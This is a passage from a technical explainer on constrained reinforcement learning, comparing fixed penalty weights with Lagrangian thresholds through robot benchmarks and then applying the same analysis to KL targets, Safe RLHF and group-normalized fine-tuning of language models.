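λ* also changes when the environment changes. With a threshold of two collisions a day, the delivery robot's λ* is 1. If the robot moves to a busier building, where fast driving causes five collisions a day instead of three, switching from medium to fast adds two deliveries and four collisions, so λ* falls to 0.5. At the old weight of 1, the robot would always drive at medium speed and make eight deliveries a day, although it could average 8.5 within the threshold. In a quieter building, where fast driving causes only 2.5 collisions a day, λ* rises to 4/3. At the old weight, the robot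 would drive fast every day and exceed the threshold.

The discount factor matters when rewards and costs arrive at different times. If the extra deliveries from fast driving come ten steps after the extra collisions, the exchange rate shrinks from one delivery per collision to γ¹⁰, which is 0.90 for γ = 0.99 and 0.35 for γ = 0.9.

The front a designer faces in practice also depends on the learning algorithm, because it contains only policies that training can find. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to drive in circles with two common algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). PPO's front was better and had a different shape, though the researchers call the SAC results preliminary. A single setting can also have a large effect. In *CRAX*,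 Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) lowered from 0.3 to 0.1 the setting that limits how far each PPO update may change the policy. On a task in which a robot pushes a block, this raised the returns of three constrained algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, a rise large enough that the front's slope probably changed too.

A weight that has little effect on one agent's return can greatly reduce another's. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in each of five environments to find the largest one up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalized return. This limit was 1 in a simple dark-room task, 10 in two environments and 30 in the other two. On the same goal-reaching task, it was 30 for a robot modelled as a point and 10 for one modelled as a car. These limits are not values of λ*,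 since they depend on the return rather than on a threshold, and the grid of multipliers was coarse.

### What a search costs

The threshold that matches a given weight is the cost the trained agent incurs, so it is easy to find, but each weight requires a full training run.

With one constraint, such as a limit on collisions, the designer can search efficiently for a weight, because raising the weight never makes the best policy collide more. If a weight of 1 gives too many collisions and a weight of 4 gives fewer than the limit allows, the next run can use a weight of 2. The search is less reliable when chance affects the results, as in deep reinforcement learning, so researchers repeat each run with several seeds, which are starting values for the random number generator.

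With several constraints, each weight affects all the costs, and the simplest search is a grid. The following table uses the figures from Spoor and colleagues' experiments, which had 25 values for the weight, 10 seeds and about 23 core-hours per run. (A core-hour is one processor core working for one hour.)

| Constraints | Combinations of weights | Runs with 10 seeds | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
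| 1 | 25 | 250 | 5,750 |
| 2 | 625 | 6,250 | About 144,000 |
| 4 | 390,625 | 3,906,250 | About 90 million |

Searching for the weights on a computer with 16 cores would take 15 days for one constraint, a little over a year for two and about 640 years for four. Even with the seven values per weight that Roy and colleagues tried for their video game character, four constraints would take 2,401 runs before repeating any of them. Dual ascent takes one run per seed regardless of the number of constraints, although that run may have to be longer.

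### Twenty-five weights on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues ran such a search on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, each with one constraint. In four navigation tasks, a robot on a flat surface drives in circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the other four, simulated bodies called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant move forward as fast as they can under a speed limit.

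For each task, the researchers trained PPO agents with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced logarithmically from 0.1 to 10. Every run lasted 35 million steps, and they averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training. They then compared a fixed multiplier chosen from these results, dual ascent, and PID control at two thresholds per task. With 10 seeds per setting, this came to 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on 16 cores.

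The measured fronts have quite different shapes. In the circle task, the return rises steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and then hardly changes, so a threshold of 10 reduces the return considerably and one of 100 makes little difference. The button task's front is nearly straight. Hopper's front is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

The measured front for Hopper cannot be the true one, because it gets steeper in places as the threshold rises, and the true front never does when the agent may randomize. Either training did not reach the best policies, or averaging over seeds and smoothing distorted the curve.

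From the curves of cost against multiplier, Spoor and colleagues read off the λ* that should match each threshold.

| Task | λ* at a threshold of 25 | Other threshold | λ* at the other threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 10 | 1.07 |
| Goal | 2.31 | 10 | 4.67 |
| Button | 4.33 | 10 | 7.95 |
| Push | 0.73 | 10 | 2.24 |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 400 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 400 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 400 | 0.79 |
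| Ant | 1.28 | 400 | 0.61 |

In every row, the stricter threshold has the larger λ*, as the theory predicts. The size of the change is much harder to predict. Tightening the threshold from 25 to 10 raises λ* by a third in the circle task but triples it in the pushing task. At a threshold of 25, the largest value is about six times the smallest, even though the same robot performs both tasks. (Hopper's 0.07 lies outside the range of multipliers in the sweep, so it is less certain than the others.)

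### Fixed weights against automatic ones

The next table shows the average costs when the researchers trained new agents for a threshold of 25.

| Task | Fixed λ* | Dual ascent | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 4.75 | 19.94 | 23.37 |
| Goal | 25.48 | 25.52 | 30.84 |
| Button | 14.11 | 26.73 | 24.85 |
| Push | 28.05 | 25.35 | 20.36 |
| Hopper | 6.31 | 24.54 | 26.56 |
| Walker2d | 2.96 | 22.64 | 29.82 |
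| HalfCheetah | 4.82 | 22.26 | 16.76 |
| Ant | 0.52 | 27.75 | 18.60 |

In the goal task, all three methods exceed the threshold, two of them by 2%. Over all 16 combinations of task and threshold, dual ascent keeps the average cost within the threshold 12 times, and the other two methods do so nine times each. Dual ascent's worst average is 11% over the threshold, compared with 27% for the fixed multiplier and 175% for PID control.

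Although the fixed multiplier was chosen using a complete sweep of the same task, it used about a quarter of the allowance or less in five of the eight tasks. In the circle task, the multiplier chosen for a cost of 25 produced a cost of 4.75, and the one chosen for a cost of 10 produced 3.91. Unused allowance is sometimes harmless, as in the circle task, where the agent with the fixed multiplier had a higher return than the one trained by dual ascent. It was harmful in Ant, where the fixed multiplier led to an average return of −2,602, with enormous variation between seeds, while dual ascent reached 3,387.

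Spoor and colleagues attribute such deviations to smoothing in their estimate of the front. Ties at λ* could also cause them, because a fixed weight can then lead to either end of a straight edge of the front. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar result for a simulated car that has to press buttons. With a fixed λ, one version of the paper's algorithm either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward.

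PID control probably did poorly because of its settings, which may have made the controller too slow. Spoor and colleagues tested one configuration, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ at 0.0001 and no derivative term, whereas Stooke and colleagues had used values such as 1 and 0.001. In the goal task with a threshold of 10, the final cost was 27.47, an excess of about 17.5. An excess of that size adds only 0.00175 to the integral term at each update. If the controller updated the multiplier once per epoch, this would have raised the multiplier by about 3 over the 1,750 training epochs, whereas λ* was 4.67.

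The researchers conclude that no method is consistently best and that the ranking depends on the threshold. If meeting the threshold matters most, dual ascent looks somewhat better in their figures than this conclusion suggests. They marked as best the method with the highest return among those within the limit, so a method that met every threshold but always had a slightly lower return than another method within the limit would never have been marked best.

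### Why these multipliers are not penalties

A designer can't take 2.31 from the table above and subtract 2.31 times the cost from the reward. Spoor and colleagues rescaled the gradients during training, following Stooke and colleagues. The gradients $\nabla J_r$ and $\nabla J_c$ are the directions in which small changes to the network's parameters raise the return and the cost fastest. Each update follows

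$$(1-u)\,\nabla J_r - u\,\beta\,\nabla J_c, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lVert\nabla J_r\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_c\rVert}.$$

Dividing by 1 − u gives $\nabla J_r - \lambda\beta\,\nabla J_c$, so the effective weight on the cost is λβ, and β changes throughout training. If the reward gradient is three times as long as the cost gradient, a multiplier of 2.31 acts like a weight of 6.9. If the reward gradient is later half as long as the cost gradient, the same multiplier acts like a weight of 1.2.

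With exact gradients, the rescaling would also make any fixed multiplier λ above 1 push the agent towards the lowest possible cost, and any below 1 towards the highest possible return. At a policy on the Pareto front where neither gradient is zero, the two gradients point in the same direction, since otherwise a small change to the policy could improve one objective without worsening the other. The factor β makes them equally long, so the update reduces to $(1-2u)\nabla J_r$, which is zero only for λ = 1. At that value, training could stop anywhere on the front. The measured costs change more gradually with λ, presumably because training uses noisy estimates of the gradients and a moving average of β.

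The reported values of λ* are therefore not slopes of the front, so they don't measure how much return a unit of cost is worth. Six of the eight values for a threshold of 25 lie between 0.7 and 1.7, perhaps largely because of the rescaling. Weights in an ordinary reward function would probably differ far more, because the agents' returns range from about 4 in the button task to over 3,000 for Walker2d. The experiments still show that no single multiplier suits every task, even when differences in scale are removed.

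### Weights and thresholds for a camera robot

Kent and Chernova (2020) provide a rare table with both weights and thresholds for the same problem in *Human-Centric Active Perception for Autonomous Observation*. They simulated Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot, filming an astronaut at work on the International Space Station. The reward depends on how much of the astronaut's workspace the camera covers, and from how close. The three costs are for collision risk, intruding on the astronaut, and using power. Each task lasts about 180 seconds, and no cost can exceed 1 per second.

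The table below adds a last column that gives each cost weight divided by the reward weight. The costs are listed in the order collision, intrusion, power.

| Scenario | Weight on reward | Weights on costs | Thresholds | Cost weights divided by reward weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: avoid collisions | 0.67 | 0.33, 0, 0 | 1, 180, 180 | 0.49, 0, 0 |
| 2: also save power | 0.33 | 0.41, 0, 0.26 | 1, 180, 40 | 1.24, 0, 0.79 |
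| 3: also limit intrusion | 0.35 | 0.43, 0.22, 0 | 1, 20, 180 | 1.23, 0.63, 0 |
| 4: limit all three | 0.27 | 0.34, 0.17, 0.22 | 1, 20, 40 | 1.26, 0.63, 0.81 |

After division, the weight on collisions is the same in scenarios 2 to 4, apart from rounding, and so are the weights on intrusion and power wherever they apply. The original weights vary more because each row sums to 1, so adding a power cost lowers all the others. Between scenarios 3 and 4, for instance, the original weight on collisions falls from 0.43 to 0.34. The only real change is between scenario 1 and the others, where the divided weight on collisions rises from 0.49 to about 1.24, although the collision threshold is 1 throughout.

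The thresholds are easier to interpret than the weights. A limit of 180 has no effect in a 180-second task, so it is equivalent to giving that cost a weight of zero. Each of the other limits is a budget in the units of its cost.

An expert chose the weights in advance, so the table does not show which weights the thresholds imply. Kent and Chernova solved the constrained version with a linear program, which can also produce the optimal multipliers. Comparing these with the expert's weights would have directly tested human judgement. They found that both methods performed about equally well on three tasks, in which the astronaut ran experiments, inspected a surface or carried equipment.

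They preferred thresholds for choosing settings, because weights need trial runs and may not carry over to a new task. However, the weighted problem took about one second to solve, while the linear program took a median of 237 seconds, so only the weighted version could replan while the astronaut moved unexpectedly. This difference in speed applies to planning with a known model, since an agent that learns by trial and error has no linear program to solve.

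### Constrained algorithms from 2019 to 2026

Ray and colleagues made the first large comparison with Safety Gym, training agents on its 18 constrained environments with a cost threshold of 25 and three seeds. To combine results across environments, they divided each agent's return and excess cost by those of an unconstrained PPO agent.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
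| PPO, unconstrained | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with dual ascent | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO with dual ascent | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 |

The Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization, an older relative of PPO) both removed about 98% of the excess cost, while CPO, which is supposed to keep every policy within the threshold, left more than half of it. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's result to approximation errors and noted that the result contradicted the original CPO paper. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, so bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation.

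The low returns show that the Lagrangian agents met the limit by hardly moving, which leads to few accidents. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO with dual ascent had a normalized return of 0.0.

Results for single tasks are less consistent than these averages. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Adaptive Pareto Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested six of the environments with five seeds. At a threshold of 25, PPO with dual ascent met the limit on four tasks, TRPO with dual ascent on two and CPO on none. Some misses were tiny, such as a cost of 25.27. At a threshold of 50, each Lagrangian method met the limit on three tasks. A looser threshold isn't necessarily easier to meet. In the easier button task, PPO with dual ascent had a cost of 23 when the limit was 25 and a cost of 73 when it was 50.

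Tomilin and colleagues' CRAX benchmark runs on graphics processors, which made a much larger comparison practical. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and each agent trains for 500 million steps with ten seeds. An algorithm counts as safe on a task if its average cost is below 25. The last column shows the number of cases, out of 24, in which an algorithm had the highest return among the safe algorithms.

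| Algorithm | Treatment of the cost | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Best safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Dual ascent | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPOPID | PID control | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each policy update | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |

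PPOCost is the weighted formulation with one fixed weight. It did as well as dual ascent on the easiest level, but as the tasks got harder, typically with more hazards, fewer agents stayed within the limit with the same weight. A weight chosen for each task and level would presumably do better, but finding each one would require a separate search. Dual ascent was safe in 23 of 24 cases, although other safe algorithms usually earned more reward.

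Dual ascent can also keep costs close to the limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, the algorithm with access to the true cost had average costs between 18.5 and 20.8 on all six tasks with a threshold of 20. Its return collapsed on two of these tasks, so an algorithm can keep its average cost close to the threshold and still be useless.

Researchers disagree about how much tuning dual ascent needs. According to Tomilin and colleagues, it keeps the cost near the threshold under most settings, and the return depends mainly on the settings of the underlying learning algorithm. *CSPO* (2026) instead finds it sensitive to the starting weight, since a high one often makes the agent too cautious and a low one can lead to long periods of violation. *SGPC* (2026) likewise reports that the costs of Lagrangian methods oscillate near a threshold of 25. Both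 papers propose a rival algorithm, which is an incentive to emphasize the standard one's weaknesses. The very long training runs in CRAX may also give the weight time to adjust from a bad starting value.

When the threshold is zero, plain dual ascent can never lower the weight, because the cost can never fall below the threshold. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) tested ten existing algorithms at this threshold on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. CPO had a lower cost than both Lagrangian methods on every task, reversing the 2019 ranking, but its return was negative on five of the seven. On the harder navigation tasks, no algorithm came close to zero cost, including the paper's own. When a car had to reach goals, for example, PPO with dual ascent finished 45% of episodes without a violation and CPO finished 82%. Raising the threshold to 15 made the existing algorithms less safe on the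 easier tasks and hardly increased their rewards.

### Choosing and checking a threshold in practice

If the designer is free to choose the threshold, it helps to see the shape of the front first. Three or four runs of dual ascent with different thresholds may be enough, instead of a sweep over 25 weights, and the designer knows roughly where on the front each run should end. In the circle task, these runs would show that lowering the cost from 100 to 20 sacrifices almost no reward, while going below 20 sacrifices a lot. A designer whose threshold comes from a regulator can skip this step.

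Spoor and colleagues also recommend comparing algorithms using at least one threshold from a steep part of the front and one from a flat part, such as 20 and 150 for the circle task or 15 and 40 for the goal task. The usual single threshold of 25 can favour an algorithm that would lose at 10.

Because results vary between seeds, Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter threshold than the one they need to meet. A suitable margin depends on the spread. With dual ascent at a threshold of 25, the standard deviation of the cost was 0.56 in the goal task and 7.73 in the circle task. If costs follow a bell curve, about 95% of runs meet the threshold when the average cost is 1.64 standard deviations below it. The average would then need to be 24.1 in the goal task and 12.3 in the circle task, assuming the spread stays the same at the stricter threshold. The margin reduces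 the return by roughly its size times the slope of the front, so the loss is small where the front is flat.

A designer who needs only one policy can save compute by training several seeds at the original threshold and keeping the best policy that meets it. They should then measure that policy again in new episodes, since it may have met the threshold by luck the first time.

The reliability of the reported averages depends on the number of seeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on the eight easiest tasks and calculated how uncertain the results would have been with fewer. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% either side of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and narrowed slowly after that. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to agree.

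An average cost also doesn't show how many runs meet the threshold. Dual ascent's average meets it in the circle task, at 19.94, and exceeds it in the goal task, at 25.52. But if costs follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the circle runs exceed the threshold, some by a lot, while nearly all the goal runs are within 1.5 of it. Readers could see this difference if papers reported the cost of every seed, or at least the share of seeds that meet the threshold and the worst result.

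## Thresholds and weights in fine-tuning large models

Developers face the same choice when they fine-tune a large language model, that is, train an existing model further to change how it responds. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward model outputs a score r(x, y). The predicted probability that people prefer y to y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

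Developers usually want a fine-tuned model to have more than one quality. A model that refuses every request is harmless but unhelpful, so some developers train separate models to score helpfulness and harm. Developers also want the fine-tuned model to stay close to the original, because a model that drifts far from it can produce strange responses that score well but aren't good. They can give each of these aims a weight or a threshold.

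### A KL coefficient or a KL target

The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence $D(\pi)$ between the new model and the original is zero if both give every response the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours responses that the original rarely gave. With a fixed KL coefficient β, the developer maximizes $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D(\pi)$, which is the weighted formulation. With a KL target δ, the developer instead maximizes $\mathbb{E}[r]$ subject to $D(\pi) \le \delta$, which is the constrained formulation.

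The divergence depends on the policy's own probabilities, so unlike an ordinary cost, it isn't linear in the occupancy measure. The two forms are still equivalent if the policy is unrestricted. A mixture of two policies has at most the average of their divergences, which is enough for the supporting-line argument. Any positive target is strictly feasible, since the original model has a divergence of zero.

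The equivalence is in fact cleaner than for ordinary costs. For a single prompt, let $\pi_\beta(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} / Z$, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the weighted objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_\beta(y)}\right].$$

The last expectation is the divergence of π from $\pi_\beta$, which is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. Each coefficient therefore has exactly one best policy, without ties like those between medium and fast driving.

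Suppose half of the original model's responses are good and score 1, and the other half are bad and score 0.

| Coefficient β | Chance of the good response | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 |

A target of 0.11 thus gives the same policy as a coefficient of 1. As with the delivery robot, doubling the scores would change the best policy with the coefficient but not with the target.

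Many developers already use a KL target without calling it a constraint. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, describe a common procedure, introduced by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, that adjusts the coefficient during training:

$$e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{D - \delta}{\delta},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + \eta e).$$

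The clip function keeps e between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 0.5 and η = 0.1, a divergence of 0.55 raises the coefficient by 1%, and any divergence of 0.6 or more raises it by 2%. This update is dual ascent with proportional steps, so the coefficient acts as a Lagrange multiplier.

A developer can also use both forms in one problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the usual objective for safe fine-tuning with a fixed coefficient β on the divergence and a threshold on harm. For a given harm multiplier λ, exactly one policy is optimal, and it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}$. Because that policy is unique, it must also solve the constrained problem when λ equals the optimal multiplier λ*. The scalarization fallacy therefore causes no error here, at least for an unrestricted policy. The developer still has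 to find λ*, and if β is small, the policy changes sharply as λ passes through the region where two kinds of response score almost equally.

### Rewards that stop being useful

A threshold can also mark the point beyond which a reward model is no longer reliable. In 2022 Gao and colleagues showed that training a language model to score ever higher on a reward model eventually makes its responses worse. This is called overoptimization, and one example is a model that becomes wordy to appear expert. Moskovitz and colleagues call the score at which quality starts to fall the proxy point. (Ted Moskovitz also led the work on ReLOAD.)

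Each reward model has its own proxy point, the score above which further increases indicate a worse response instead of a better one. If a developer adds the rewards with fixed weights and stops training when quality drops, one reward may be well past its proxy point while another is still below it. The researchers therefore wanted each reward to reach its proxy point and go no further.

They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely the response matches the wording of a person's actual reply. The other measures whether the response has the same intent as that reply, such as asking a question or giving information. They judged quality by averaging three measures of wording and three of diversity instead of asking people.

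They located the proxy points in three steps:

1. They trained models on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded both rewards and the quality score throughout training.
2. They fitted a surface to the quality score as a function of the two rewards, leaving out regions with little data.
3. They took the highest point of the surface, at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

The joint point differed from the two points found by looking at each reward separately, because the rewards are correlated. Thresholds set at the joint point gave better results.

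The researchers then compared several ways to use these numbers.

| Method | Main objective | Condition on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximize a fixed weighted sum, with a KL target | None |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize the weighted squared distances from the proxy points | None |
| All-PPO | Maximize a fixed weighted sum | At most its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | At least its proxy point |
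| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | Exactly its proxy point |

In ξ-PPO, the multiplier on each reward rises while the reward is below its proxy point and falls while it is above. An exact target needs multipliers of either sign, so the researchers squeeze them between −1 and 1. If intent reaches 0.52, for example, its multiplier keeps falling and can become negative, which penalizes the model for matching intent too often. In μ-PPO, the effective weight cannot fall below zero, so nothing pushes a reward back down once it has passed its proxy point.

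μ-PPO and ξ-PPO produced the best quality scores, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end. μ-PPO went on raising intent past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. All-PPO stayed below both points but trained less stably. The comparison with fixed weights was reasonably fair, since the researchers chose the weights for PPO from ten runs, as many as they had used to find the proxy points. When they trained three times as long, ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO, whose weights they had tuned for the shorter run.

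Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that adjusting the multipliers during training helps partly because training with fixed multipliers, even optimal ones, may not reach a saddle point. If the policy is unrestricted, this can't be because several policies tie for best, since the divergence term in the objective leaves only one best policy. Adjusting the multipliers more likely helps because the right balance between the two rewards changes between early training, when both are low, and the end.

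The thresholds had to be quite accurate. When the researchers lowered both by 10%, quality improved faster at first but levelled off lower. When they raised both by 10%, the KL objective had no effect and the rewards rose past the useful range. Nobody could have chosen 0.48 and 0.23 by intuition, so thresholds lose their main advantage here.

To avoid the ten preliminary runs, the researchers also used a search algorithm, Nelder–Mead, to adjust the thresholds within a single run according to the quality score. This gave good results in 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for the preliminary runs and one final run of ξ-PPO. The search had to start near the original model's scores, because otherwise the algorithm produced pairs of thresholds that no model could reach. The researchers also warn that the feasible region was small, so the starting values may already have included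 a good pair.

All these methods need some access to the true measure of quality. In this experiment, the researchers chose a quality score that would fall when either reward rose too far, and they did not try to model human preferences. The results show that constraints can hold rewards at a known good point, but not that people would prefer the responses.

### Helpfulness with a limit on harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University applied a threshold to harm in *Safe RLHF*. They first had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for instance, a model might give a detailed answer or refuse. The detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the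 refusal for harmlessness, so annotators don't have to decide which matters more.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings and the safety labels together train a cost model, c. If people judged $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$, the cost model minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(c(y_1) - c(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 c(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 c(y_2)\big),$$

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term puts the two responses in the right order. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the cost scale a meaningful zero.

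Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limited the expected cost instead, with an adjustable setting to make the limit stricter or looser. The difference matters more here than for the robot, because costs can be negative, so safe responses can cancel out harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which a threshold of 0 would allow even though one response in ten is harmful according to the cost model. A limit on the share of harmful responses would be easier to interpret.

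Training alternates between updating the language model with PPO and updating the multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also process images, describes its training as similar and gives the rule for the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\lambda\,(J_c - d).$$

It estimates $J_c$ with a moving average of recent costs. The update is dual ascent on the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive and makes it change faster as it gets larger. With α = 0.1 and an excess of 0.5, one update raises a multiplier of 1 to 1.05 and a multiplier of 10 to 16.5.

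Safe RLHF-V also puts the KL penalty into both the reward and the cost, and divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. If the same penalty βD is subtracted from the reward and added to the cost, the result is

$$\frac{(r - \beta D) - \lambda\,(c + \beta D)}{1 + \lambda} = \frac{r - \lambda c}{1 + \lambda} - \beta D.$$

The weight on the divergence therefore stays at β however large λ becomes. If the divergence penalty were only in the reward, a large λ would weaken it just when the model was changing to reduce harm.

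Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, in three rounds. From the second round on, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training data. In human evaluations, the final model was both more helpful and less harmful than the original. Dai and colleagues also report that Safe RLHF handled the conflict between the two aims better than reward shaping, which keeps the balance between them fixed.

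In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight should do as well as the multiplier by the end of a single round, because with the KL penalty each weight has one best policy. The multiplier probably helps because nobody has to search for the weight again when the prompts, reward model and cost model change between rounds.

### Guarantees for constrained fine-tuning

Later researchers have tried to prove that such methods find the constrained optimum. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to turn questions into database queries, reaches much the same conclusion about the duality gap as Paternain and colleagues. If some setting of the network's parameters is strictly feasible, the gap depends mainly on how far the network is from being able to represent every policy.

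*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on people's comparisons without a reinforcement learning stage. The paper bounds the loss of reward and the violation of the threshold. These bounds don't yet cover policies with parameters, such as neural networks, because the problem can then be non-convex.

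A developer also can't use a guarantee about the optimum to determine how likely a particular trained model is to meet its threshold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for offering no guarantee about that likelihood, and replaces the limit on the average with one that must hold with high probability.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to a fixed weight but apply it only to the excess over the threshold:

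$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda \max\{J_c(\pi) - d,\; 0\}.$$

The delivery robot example shows why this can work where an ordinary weight fails. With a threshold of 2 and λ = 1.5, medium driving scores 8, fast driving scores 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, and the even mixture, which has no excess, scores 9. The mixture is now the only best policy. By the supporting-line inequality, any λ above λ* gives the constrained optimum exactly, so the developer only needs a large enough weight.

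Pandit and colleagues prove a weaker result that doesn't depend on λ*. They state that the excess is at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest absolute value of the reward. (If rewards can be negative, two returns can differ by as much as 2R, so λ should be at least 2R/ε.) In practice they use a moderate fixed weight. The penalty depends on the average over all responses, so it is not a reward for each response. The algorithm has to estimate that average and switch the penalty on and off as the average crosses the threshold.

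### Normalizing scores within a group

Many developers now fine-tune models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no value network. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

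In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) combine GRPO with dual ascent. They use costs of 0 or 1, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues did for video game characters, so each threshold is a maximum frequency. They found that it matters whether the developer adds up the weighted rewards and then normalizes the sum, or normalizes each reward and then adds up the weighted results.

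Suppose a group has four responses, and the developer weights helpfulness at 0.2 and harmlessness at 0.8. Helpfulness scores are 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 5, and harmlessness scores are 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
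| B | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.56 | −0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.56 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.30 | −1.0 |

Adding first makes the helpful but harmful B more likely and the harmless but unhelpful C less likely. Normalizing first does the opposite, as a developer who cares mostly about harmlessness would expect.

The general formula shows where the difference comes from. Write $Z_j$ for reward j after normalization, $\sigma_j$ for its standard deviation in the group, and $\sigma_S$ for the standard deviation of the weighted sum. Subtracting the average from the sum leaves $\sum_j \lambda_j \sigma_j Z_j$, so dividing by $\sigma_S$ gives

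$$A_{\text{adding first}} = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j \sigma_j}{\sigma_S}\, Z_j, \qquad A_{\text{normalizing first}} = \sum_j \lambda_j Z_j.$$

In the example, $\sigma_S$ is 1.08, so the effective weights are 0.2 × 5/1.08 = 0.93 on helpfulness and 0.8 × 0.5/1.08 = 0.37 on harmlessness. Helpfulness therefore counts two and a half times as much as harmlessness, although the developer wanted harmlessness to count four times as much as helpfulness. Correlations between the rewards also affect the effective weights, because they change $\sigma_S$.

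Whether this is a distortion depends on what the weights are meant to compare. Within a group, adding first keeps the weights on the original scores, so one point of harmlessness is still worth four points of helpfulness. Normalizing first keeps the weights on the standardized scores, but changes the weights on the original scores to 0.2/5 = 0.04 for helpfulness and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for harmlessness, a ratio of 1 to 40. The multipliers in Constrained GRPO are therefore not slopes of the Pareto front, and neither are those that Spoor and colleagues measured with rescaled gradients.

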